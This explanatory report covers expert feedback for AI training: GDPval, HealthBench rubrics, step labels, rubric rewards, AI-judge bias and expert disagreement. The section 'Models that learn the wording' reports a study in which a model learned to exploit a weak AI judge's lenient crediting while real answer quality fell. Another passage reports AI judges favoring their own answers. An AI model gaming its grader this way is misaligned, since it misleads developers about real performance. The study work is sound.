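An expert can read only a tiny fraction of what a model writes during training, so developers try to reuse each judgment. They ask professionals to compare finished work, write rubrics, or mark each step of reasoning. Rubrics are easy to reuse, but an AI judge usually applies them, and AI judges have their own biases.

### Comparing finished work

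GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, uses blind comparisons as Arena does, but the judges are professionals and the prompts are whole work assignments. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually with files to work from, and the professional's own finished product. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

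To grade a model, another expert in the same occupation ranks two or more unlabeled pieces of work and explains the ranking in writing. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the expert finds its work at least as good as the professional's. The best model in the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 percent.

The written explanations help developers fix problems. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. OpenAI then prompted the model to turn its files into images and inspect them before submitting. The squares disappeared, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

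A slightly dull report and a dangerous one count as the same loss in a win rate. OpenAI therefore asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. They most often called it acceptable but weaker. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 percent that were "catastrophic". In another 23 percent, the expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

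The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. OpenAI also had an interest in the results, though a competitor's model ranked first.

Experts took 109 minutes on average to review a piece of work for the first time, compared with 404 minutes to do the task. Judging was easier than doing the work, which is the premise behind preference data, but it still took about a quarter as long. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model.

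To save time, Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automatic grader based on GPT-5. Its choices matched the experts' 66 percent of the time, while two experts agreed 71 percent of the time. Picking winners at random would give 50 percent. The grader did worse on outputs from OpenAI's own strongest models, and OpenAI still recommends using human experts.

### Scoring with a rubric

Experts who write rubrics do most of their work before any model answers. The best-known example in medicine is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025). According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote a separate rubric for each of HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 criteria in all. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. Others came from physicians' attempts to provoke bad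 answers and from common health searches.

An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Good features earn points and harmful ones lose points. *TheraAgent* (2026), which uses part of HealthBench to test a treatment-planning system, gives the scoring rule as the points obtained divided by the maximum possible:

score = points for all criteria met / total points for the positive criteria

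Suppose someone writes that their father's speech was slurred and his arm was weak for ten minutes, but he now feels fine. A physician might write these four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the family to get emergency care now | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that a brief stroke could cause these symptoms | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Asks them to note when the symptoms began | +3 | Met | Met |
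| Suggests waiting for a routine appointment | −8 | Not met | Met |

The maximum is 18 points. Answer A gets 13, for a score of 0.72. Answer B gets 5 + 3 − 8, or 0.

A casual voter might prefer B because it explains more and sounds reassuring. A physician would probably choose A, but the developer could not learn from that vote that B's main fault was the advice to wait, which the rubric shows.

The weights matter as much as the criteria. Under this rubric, B's good explanation and dangerous advice together score 0, the same as a blank reply. If the penalty were 4 points instead of 8, B would score 0.22. Physicians have to make such trade-offs when they write the rubric, before they know what mistakes a model will make.

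HealthBench also has 34 standard criteria that several physicians validated. They cover critical behavior, such as sending people to emergency care, and apply to 3,671 of the conversations. In OpenAI's original 2025 results, its o3 model scored 60 percent on the full benchmark. *Medmarks* describes a harder set of 1,000 conversations on which leading models scored below 32 percent. These results are too old to show how well current models perform.

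### Marking each step

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, or make one early mistake that ruins an otherwise careful solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the individual steps of a model's solutions to math problems as correct, incorrect or neutral. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and trained a reward model to predict whether each step was correct.

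One way to score a whole solution is to multiply the predicted chances that each of its steps is correct. If a solution has three steps with chances of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30, its score is about 0.29. The separate chances also show that the third step is the likely problem, which a single score for the whole solution would not reveal.

The team then had a model write many solutions to each test problem and used a reward model to pick one. The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78 percent of the problems, compared with 72 percent for one trained only on whether final answers were right. This experiment did not test whether training the model on step rewards would make it write better solutions.

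Labeling individual steps takes a lot of human work, and it suits mathematics better than legal memos, where the quality of one paragraph may depend on the next.

### Training on a rubric

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used about 20,000 prompts in medicine and a similar number in science. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged every answer against the criteria. Software then calculated the reward by dividing the combined weight of the criteria met by the total weight of all the criteria.

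An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then made answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose four answers to the stroke question score 0.72, 0.44, 0.17 and 0. The average is 0.33, so training would favor the first two. The process then repeated with new answers from the updated model.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from showing the judge what to look for. But a developer can no longer see exactly how each criterion affected the reward.

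With this version, the model scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on ratings from a judge with no rubric. It also scored 7 percent higher on a difficult part of GPQA, the multiple-choice science test. A further experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and another 1,000 for testing:

| How the model was trained | HealthBench score |
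|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The AI-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' when the AI had a good answer to work from. This finding is partly contrary to Scale's commercial interest. Physicians may be able to provide one good answer and let a model write the rubric, though this experiment covers only one small model and one benchmark.

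Most of the gain over plain ratings came from giving the judge a reference answer. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than a judge with a reference answer, but the table shows a difference of only 0.3 points. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the main HealthBench results, so the model may have learned to exploit that judge's weaknesses as well as to give better medical answers. The gain on GPQA is smaller but more convincing because the questions have fixed answers.

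### Models that learn the wording

A second team at Scale, which included three of the same researchers, tested this possibility directly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the same Qwen model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI). GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then rechecked the answers against the same rubrics.

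The researchers counted how often all three rechecking models rejected credit that the training judge had only just begun to give the model for a criterion.

| Training judge | Subject | Share of new credit that all three models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

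The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench and then lost a quarter of its gain, even though its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316. A stronger judge costs more to run, but much of the training with the weaker one was wasted in this experiment.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the kinds of mistake were nearly the same. When a criterion required two things, the judges sometimes gave full credit to an answer that included only one. They also counted points that an answer only implied, or accepted a statement on the right topic in place of the specific fact. A criterion such as "recommends a blood test and explains what it would show" is therefore risky, because an answer that only names the test may earn full credit.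 Splitting it into two criteria would remove that problem.

Rechecking answers with three leading models is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the model being trained. They showed the model a rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rose while training was teaching the model to meet the rubric properly. With the weak judge, it stopped rising at about the point where real improvement stopped, so a developer could use it to decide when to end training.

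A strong judge does not help when the rubric leaves out something important. AI judges using the rubric preferred answers from the model trained with the strong judge over the original model's answers, while AI judges without the rubric preferred the original's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

These rubrics gave every criterion a positive weight, so an answer could gain points by mentioning more of the right things and lost none for adding something false. Penalties like the −8 in the stroke example would help with errors the physician foresaw, but training can produce new ones. Mahmoud and colleagues cite other researchers who argue for writing new criteria as the model changes. Their own evidence about missing criteria comes from AI judges, and they show only a correlation between points for completeness and the fall in quality.

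### Benchmarks of professional work

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance used rubrics in *Xpertbench*, a benchmark of 1,346 longer professional tasks in finance, law, education, healthcare and other fields. In one, a credit analyst must compare two defense companies' orders, profits and cash flow. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each rubric from an expert's reference answer. Experts then rewrote the criteria so that a judge could mark each one true or false, and gave each a weight from 1 to 10. At least one other expert in the field reviewed the result.

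For 245 of the tasks, experts also graded an answer by GPT-5 and explained each decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the AI judge, received that graded example and the rubric before scoring other models' answers.

| Model | Overall | Finance | Law | Education | Engineering and applied science | Humanities and social science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 73.3% | 65.5% | 58.0% | 49.6% | 83.0% |
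| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 84.7% | 64.8% | 59.3% | 42.8% | 80.6% |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 64.5% | 73.8% | 65.1% | 55.4% | 44.9% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.1% | 62.4% | 53.9% | 52.4% | 37.3% | 69.0% |

These figures, which the paper calls success rates, are weighted shares of the criteria met. As with Epoch's hand-graded tasks, a score of 66 percent does not mean an employer could use 66 percent of the work. The top three models are less than two points apart, a gap that could easily be luck with 245 tasks. The larger differences between fields are more useful, so a bank and an engineering firm might reasonably choose different models. The scores do not include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

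ByteDance makes Doubao and runs the platform that supplied the experts, so it has a stake in both the ranking and the demand for expert data. The judge it chose, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 38.2 percent on these tasks, the lowest of the 14 models in the full results. This suggests that it was not simply biased toward its own answers, but a model that does these tasks badly may also be poor at recognizing good answers from other models.

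Liu and colleagues compared the AI judge's preferences with the experts' and found that the rate of agreement was 52 percentage points higher than the rate of disagreement, which means the judge agreed with the experts 76 percent of the time if there were no ties. Judges that weren't given a graded example did considerably worse.

Mercor, which sells expert work to AI developers, has a set of benchmarks called APEX. One tests single answers in fields such as law, medicine, finance and consulting, APEX-Agents tests longer jobs that require planning and software tools, and APEX-SWE tests software engineering. Mercor says in *LMSYS Chatbot Arena vs. Mercor's APEX benchmarks* that experts score each result against set criteria for accuracy, completeness and practical usefulness.

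Mercor advises finding promising models on Arena and then testing those with APEX. This is cheaper than testing every model on professional work, though it could eliminate a model that is dull in conversation but excellent at contract work. Mercor's comparison includes no model scores, so it does not show how often the two methods would pick different models.

### Can an AI judge replace the expert?

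AI judges have some of the same weaknesses as casual voters. In its guidance on auditing them, Google warns that they may favor longer answers, react to the order of the options and give too much weight to grammar or formatting (summarized in Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*). They can also miss unsafe answers and score related models too highly.

Presentation alone can reverse an AI judge's choice. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University found that GPT-4o changed its preference in 39.4 percent of cases when they rewrote answers as comprehensive lists. The average across five presentation features was 28.6 percent. GPT-4o is an old model, but the finding suggests that replacing human voters with an AI judge may not remove the voters' bias toward style.

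AI judges also favor their own responses, choosing them 70 percent more often than people do, according to *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, September 2026). For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40 percent of contests, the model would choose them in 68 percent when judging. The finding supports Arena's commercial interest in human votes.

Part of the gap may be justified, because a strong model's answer may be better in ways a voter missed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that better answers justified much of the self-preference in strong models. But when those models were wrong, they still tended to favor their own answers. A model that grades its own answers during training could therefore reinforce the mistakes it is worst at detecting.

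Developers sometimes use several AI judges from different companies and treat agreement among them as a sign of accuracy. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. In one part of the study, three people and five AI models rated answers to 1,182 questions about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters, where 1 means their ratings rose and fell together perfectly.

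| Quality rated | Two people | Two AI judges | One person and one AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented information | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the first two qualities, AI judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58 and 66 percent as much. Averaging more judges did not close the gap, because the judges shared the same tendencies. The gap was much smaller for the task's requirements, which a judge could check. The study covers languages with less training data for models, so the gap may be narrower in English.

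The same doubt applies to the three models that rechecked answers for Mahmoud and colleagues. The researchers compared these models with human graders and found that they agreed about as much as human graders typically agree with one another. A developer needs a comparison like this for each new kind of task before relying on a panel of AI judges.

A rubric of specific criteria can make a judge more reliable. Gunjal and colleagues tested judges on pairs of medical answers, one that practitioners had approved and one that the researchers had deliberately made worse. Judges of every size chose the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and small judges improved the most. However, deliberately worsened answers may be easier to spot than the mistakes of a model trained to maximize the judge's score.

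A judge can also use an application to find faults that a screenshot doesn't show, such as a button that does nothing. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Arena had agents operate applications that models had built. Training with rewards based only on these interactions raised a model's rating by 50 Arena points, enough to win 57 percent of contests against an otherwise equal model.

Arena also uses automatic judgments on its leaderboards. In July 2026 it introduced AutoEval, which gives new models provisional scores until enough people have voted.

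### Combining votes and rubrics

Votes and rubrics can each supply something the other lacks. Suppose a user asks for a picture of four red chairs around a round table. A grader can use a rubric to check the number of chairs, their color and the shape of the table, but it would be hard to list everything that makes the picture attractive. Voters can see at a glance which picture they like, though they may not count the chairs.

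Developers have often trained image models on a single score from a reward model that learned from human preferences. *RubricRL* (2025) proposes writing a checklist for each prompt instead, with separate criteria for details such as whether the right objects appear. Developers can then see which parts of the request the model handles badly and change how much each criterion counts.

In *How to Post-Train Text-to-Image Models* (October 2026), Arena reported training image models on 5 million preference votes together with rubric rewards. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. Another, Ideogram 4, passed every open-source model on it.

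These results suggest that a model can train on explicit requirements and still please voters. They do not show how much the rubrics contributed, since the votes alone might have produced much of the rise. Arena's voters supplied both the training data and the final ranking, which gave the models an advantage on that leaderboard. A fairer test would compare models trained on votes alone, rubrics alone and both, using judges from outside Arena.

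In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Arena combined the two differently by using people's choices to decide which written criteria belong in the rubric. An AI judge scores both images in a pair on many possible criteria, and software finds the weights that best predict which image people chose. The software also penalizes large weights, which removes most of the criteria and leaves a short list that a developer can read.

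The method shows what voters prefer, but it would give little or no weight to a criterion they routinely overlook. That may be acceptable for the lighting in a picture, but in the stroke example it could remove the 10 points for sending the father to a hospital.

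## How reliable are the experts?

Developers test AI judges by comparing them with experts, so an expert's mistake can look like a mistake by the AI. Experts often disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier scores. They would resolve some of these disagreements if they checked their work again, but others come from differences in professional standards.

### Measuring agreement

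The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It can make raters look more reliable than they are when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two physicians check the same 100 answers against one criterion:

| | Second physician: met | Second physician: not met |
|---|---|---|
| First physician: met | 75 | 10 |
| First physician: not met | 10 | 5 |

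They agree on 80 answers. But each physician marked 85 answers as "met", so they would often have agreed even if they had handed out those verdicts at random. Both would have said "met" 72.25 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.85) and "not met" 2.25 percent of the time (0.15 × 0.15), for a total of 74.5 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters get beyond that level:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

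Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each physician had marked half the answers as "met", the same 80 percent raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. The low kappa points to a real weakness, because each physician found 15 failures but they agreed on only five.

Studies of AI graders often use another measure, macro F1. It treats one rater's verdicts as correct, scores the other rater separately on "met" and "not met", and averages the two scores. For each verdict, the score is:

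F1 = 2 × correct uses / (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed uses)

The two physicians have an F1 score of 0.88 on "met" and 0.33 on "not met", which average to a macro F1 of 0.61. A grader that marked every answer "met" would agree with each physician 85 percent of the time, more often than they agree with each other, but its macro F1 would be only 0.46.

### Agreement in HealthBench and GDPval

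To check HealthBench's AI grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met the benchmark's standard criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these verdicts, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case paired one answer with one criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases.

Nearly all the cases had just two physicians, so raw agreement was about 78 percent. The physicians marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, so they would agree about 65 percent of the time by chance. By this rough calculation, kappa was a little under 0.4.

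OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the test with Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, which scored 0.698, while the physicians scored 0.672.

GDPval reports 71 percent agreement between two experts and 66 percent between the AI grader and experts. Patwardhan and colleagues counted half an agreement when one grader called a comparison a tie and the other picked a winner, so these rates are not the percentage of identical verdicts. They did not report kappa, which they considered less suitable for graders who could choose a win, a tie or a loss.

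Chance agreement in GDPval also depends on how often the model wins. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's 12.5 percent of the time. Ignoring ties, two experts who each picked GPT-4o at random at that rate would agree 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a model that won half its contests. This helps explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models.

An AI grader can match the experts' level of agreement without having better judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which a panel of AI judges agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with one another. They think this is probably because the AI judges were more consistent.

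### Mistakes and professional differences

Unusually strict or lenient physicians accounted for little of the disagreement in HealthBench. Differences between physicians explained 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8 percent. The rest depended on the particular case. Removing the verdicts of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

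Missing information mattered more. For some conversations, physicians had separately recorded whether the user's message was incomplete or ambiguous, and whether the medicine itself was uncertain.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 28.0% |

If someone asks whether to stop taking a blood thinner but doesn't say why they take it, two physicians may imagine different patients and judge the same answer differently. A developer could reduce this kind of disagreement by adding the missing detail to the test question. When it isn't known which treatment works best, physicians can still agree on whether an answer says so.

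These categories explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from physicians who would grade the same case differently on another day, but none of them graded a case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who reexamined slides with borderline abnormalities repeated their original diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

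Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, asked experts to judge the same work twice. Nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. When they scored them again about three months later, only 37.5 percent of the scores were unchanged, while 37.5 percent rose by one point and 25 percent fell by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they show that experts can change their minds but are weak evidence of how often they do.

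The team also tried to make a small Llama model imitate each expert. The model was less accurate for seven of the nine experts when it was given their written scoring criteria as well as their professional background. The model may have used the criteria badly, but Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they cannot easily put into words, or that they explained their scores differently afterward. A rubric could therefore leave out part of what its author cares about.

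When a fact can settle a disagreement between experts, at least one of them has made an error. For example, if one physician says that an answer told the user to call an ambulance and another says it didn't, one of them has misread it. But two physicians may both understand an answer and still disagree about whether it should send a low-risk patient to the emergency room, because one worries more about missing an emergency and the other about an unnecessary visit. HealthBench lists risk tolerance and communication style among the reasons for disagreement. Lin and colleagues argue that such differences can be legitimate, and that an AI evaluator should represent several expert views instead of imitating one supposedly correct expert.

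### Errors in expert-written answer keys

The answer key can be wrong even for questions that are supposed to have one right answer. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organized Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit lab that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions.

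FutureHouse used its own literature-search agent, along with independent experts, to compare official answers from Humanity's Last Exam with published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that about 30 percent of the answers it checked conflicted directly with peer-reviewed papers, 50 percent had support, and 20 percent depended on interpretation. An answer that conflicts with a paper may still be right, since the paper may be mistaken. FutureHouse also had an interest in showing that its agent could find errors. Even if all the conflicts were errors, they would affect about 4 percent of the whole exam, though other subjects could also contain errors.

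The way the organizers selected questions probably raised the share that contained mistakes. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the exam's paper in *Nature*, explains that the organizers first tested each question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. A question with a wrong answer key tends to pass this test, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong.

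The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. If 4 percent of the attempts had a wrong answer key (an invented figure) and all of those stumped the models, 2,800 of the 13,000 questions, or about 22 percent, would have wrong keys. Expert reviewers then had to catch the errors, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

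The organizers replied in a revised version of Phan, Gatti and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). In their own review of a similar group of questions, experts disputed about 18 percent of the answers, or 25 percent if one expert's dissent was enough. Much of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's may therefore come from the rule for counting errors. Even an 18 percent error rate in a subject's answer key matters, because a model that answered every question correctly would score only 82 percent.

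Scale AI offered rewards for reports of significant errors about a month after announcing the exam. FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) published a revised exam in *HLE-Verified*. Many of them work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, so they also have a stake in the scores. Scores on different versions of the exam are not directly comparable.

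### Shortcuts in expert work

Humanity's Last Exam rewarded contributors for writing difficult questions. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and a question qualified only if the models failed to answer it correctly. Paying per completed task can cause another problem, because it rewards speed. Suppose a platform pays $86 for a review that takes 109 minutes. An honest reviewer earns about $47 an hour, while one who has a chatbot write the review in ten minutes earns more than $500 an hour.

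Checks on credentials vary too. OpenAI required GDPval's experts to have at least four years of experience and to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. It accepted fewer than one in ten applicants to write tasks. HealthBench's public data does not include the physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess them from the cases each physician received. They found no sign that judging cases in their own specialty affected how much physicians disagreed, but the guesses were too rough to rule out an effect.

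An expert with genuine credentials may still have a language model do the work. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that up to 40 percent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models for a summarizing task. Those were ordinary crowd workers, so the figure may not apply to physicians or lawyers, but the paper also cites evidence of language-model use in scientific peer review.

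Machine-written judgments can make experts look more reliable than they are. Two contractors who copy their verdicts from the same model will tend to agree. If a developer then uses those verdicts to test an AI judge, it may be comparing one model with another.

Most detectors look for statistical patterns in writing, so they might flag a machine-written critique. They do not work on a click for answer A or B, because a click contains no text. Zhang and colleagues instead check whether a worker's choices contain information that a language model's answers do not.

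The developer first has a language model answer the same questions as the workers, then groups the questions by the model's choice. Within each group, software measures how often a worker agrees with a colleague on the same question and subtracts how often the worker's choice on one question matches the colleague's choice on a different one.

Suppose that, on questions where the model chose A, honest workers choose A 70 percent of the time and B otherwise, and two honest workers agree on the same question 80 percent of the time. Their choices on different questions match 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so an honest worker scores 0.22 (0.80 − 0.58). A worker who copies the model always chooses A on these questions. That matches an honest worker's choice 70 percent of the time, whether they answer the same question or different ones, so the copier scores zero.

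In tests with two sets of human labels and simulated cheaters, this method was the most consistent of those compared when groups mixed honest and dishonest workers. It can catch people who answer at random or copy a model. It is less reliable when workers use a different model from the one the developer used, and it can miss someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the model's answer. Because the cheaters were simulated, the tests do not show how many real ones the method would catch. An honest expert who agrees with the model on everything would also score zero, and this becomes more likely as models improve.

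### When models match their graders

Suppose experts judge 85 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. Two of them will agree 74.5 percent of the time. An AI grader that is right 95 percent of the time will agree with an expert on 81.5 percent of the questions, and a perfect grader will agree on only 85 percent. If the developer treats each expert's verdict as the truth, the perfect grader will seem to be wrong 15 percent of the time. Training on those verdicts would penalize a model for correct answers.

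It is therefore unclear why Gemma scored slightly higher than the physicians on HealthBench. It may have better judgment, or it may just be more consistent. Developers cannot tell which from agreement alone, so they need outside evidence, such as a test result or what later happened to a patient.

Comparing models with people also becomes more expensive as the tasks get longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation nonprofit METR, rated models on tasks that people had also done, and measured difficulty by how long people took. The newest tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours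 of skilled work.

Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Experts remain valuable for such work, but it is hard to check whether they are right.

Experts may be able to keep up for longer if AI helps them. In FutureHouse's audit, the agent searched for relevant papers, which gave experts specific evidence to examine. OpenAI used models to flag possible problems in GDPval's tasks and told its experts to treat the flags as suggestions. Neither project compared experts with and without this help, so neither shows that it improved their judgment. AI help can also mislead people. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which people relied too heavily on AI suggestions,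 even when the suggestions were wrong.

### What it costs to reduce disagreement

Defenders of expert feedback argue that much of the disagreement comes from vague instructions and too few reviewers. The best evidence that clear criteria help comes from *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks. Its human raters agreed on 99.8 percent of pass-or-fail verdicts, and its AI grader agreed with them 96.2 percent of the time. After correcting for the 57.6 percent agreement expected by chance, the AI grader's kappa is 0.91.

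Other qualities are harder to turn into clear criteria. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated how well people resolved conflicts and managed projects in conversations. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders could give partial credit for business analysis.

| What the experts judged | Agreement between experts | Agreement between AI and experts |
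|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail criteria on professional tasks | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| The better of two pieces of work (GDPval) | 71%, with half credit for near misses | 66%, with half credit for near misses |
| Partial credit for business analysis | 46.7% of scores within 10 points | 40% of scores within 10 points |
| Skills shown in conversation | Kappa of 0.45 to 0.64 | Similar |

The measures differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the experts who rated conversations reached only moderate agreement, even after several rounds of practice together. In HealthBench, experts disagreed slightly more on criteria with more language about what an answer should do, but that language explained only about 1 percent of the disagreement. Rewriting criteria will therefore help most when the experts are checking for something definite.

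Adding reviewers can correct individual mistakes. If each expert is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three will be right about 90 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five about 94 percent. The improvement is smaller if the experts share a mistaken belief or all lack the same information.

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a first review cost $86 in expert time at median wages, and said that their experts' market cost was probably higher. At $86 each, the 1,980 comparisons for one model would cost about $170,000, although reviewers probably work faster when they return to a familiar task.

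Adjudication, in which another expert settles a disagreement, can require fewer judgments than giving every case to three people. At HealthBench's rate of disagreement, having two physicians judge each of 100 cases and a third judge only the disputed ones would take about 222 judgments, compared with 300 if three physicians judged every case. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used a more demanding version to check its AI grader. Three senior physicians independently judged 159 answers. To assess each physician, the researchers compared that physician's verdicts with those of the other two, and asked a fourth physician to decide when those two disagreed.

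The third physician can correct a misreading, but a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable will remain after the third verdict. If a developer keeps only the final verdict, a model answer that matches the outvoted physician's view looks simply wrong. Keeping all the verdicts takes almost no extra effort and lets the developer separate answers that every physician rejects from those that some would accept.

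## Why did agents change the feedback that training needs?

An agent's work takes much longer to check than the two mortgage answers, which a reader can check in a few minutes. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a spreadsheet. If a manager asks for last quarter's sales by region, the agent might open six files, remove duplicate orders, look up exchange rates on the web, build a table and send a two-sentence summary. A mistake at any step could make the summary wrong, but the summary shows very little of that work.

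### What a vote leaves out

Suppose two agents do this job and the manager picks the better result. That choice carries at most one bit of information, the same as the answer to a yes-or-no question. It covers the whole attempt, which may run to hundreds of steps, so the developer doesn't learn which step went wrong. A manager who sees only the final messages will probably pick the clearer one. If that agent counted returned goods as sales in its fortieth step, its summary may still look normal.

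A reviewer who reads the steps one at a time can also miss a failure. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes an agent whose terminal had frozen. The agent repeated the same empty action 819 times over 1,241 turns, but it wrote new reasoning on every turn, so each turn looked fine on its own. The developers caught this by checking whether the terminal's output ever changed.

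Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, put the difference between chat and agent training in mathematical terms. Preference training treats each answer as a single decision. The model reads a prompt, replies, and gets one reward. An agent makes a series of decisions, sees only part of its surroundings at any time, and changes them as it works. Training then tries to maximize the average of this sum:

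R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward for the first step, R₂ for the second, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Unless the developer also rewards progress along the way, every term except the last is zero, and the training algorithm has to infer from many attempts which steps tend to lead to success.

### Why people cannot score every attempt

During training, the model attempts each task many times. Developers call one complete attempt, with all its steps and tool calls, a rollout. Suppose a developer wants people to score 64 rollouts for each of 1,000 tasks and allows ten minutes per rollout. The 64,000 reviews would take about 10,700 hours, more than five years of work for one full-time reviewer. Training also changes the model, so its next attempts at the same tasks would need new scores.

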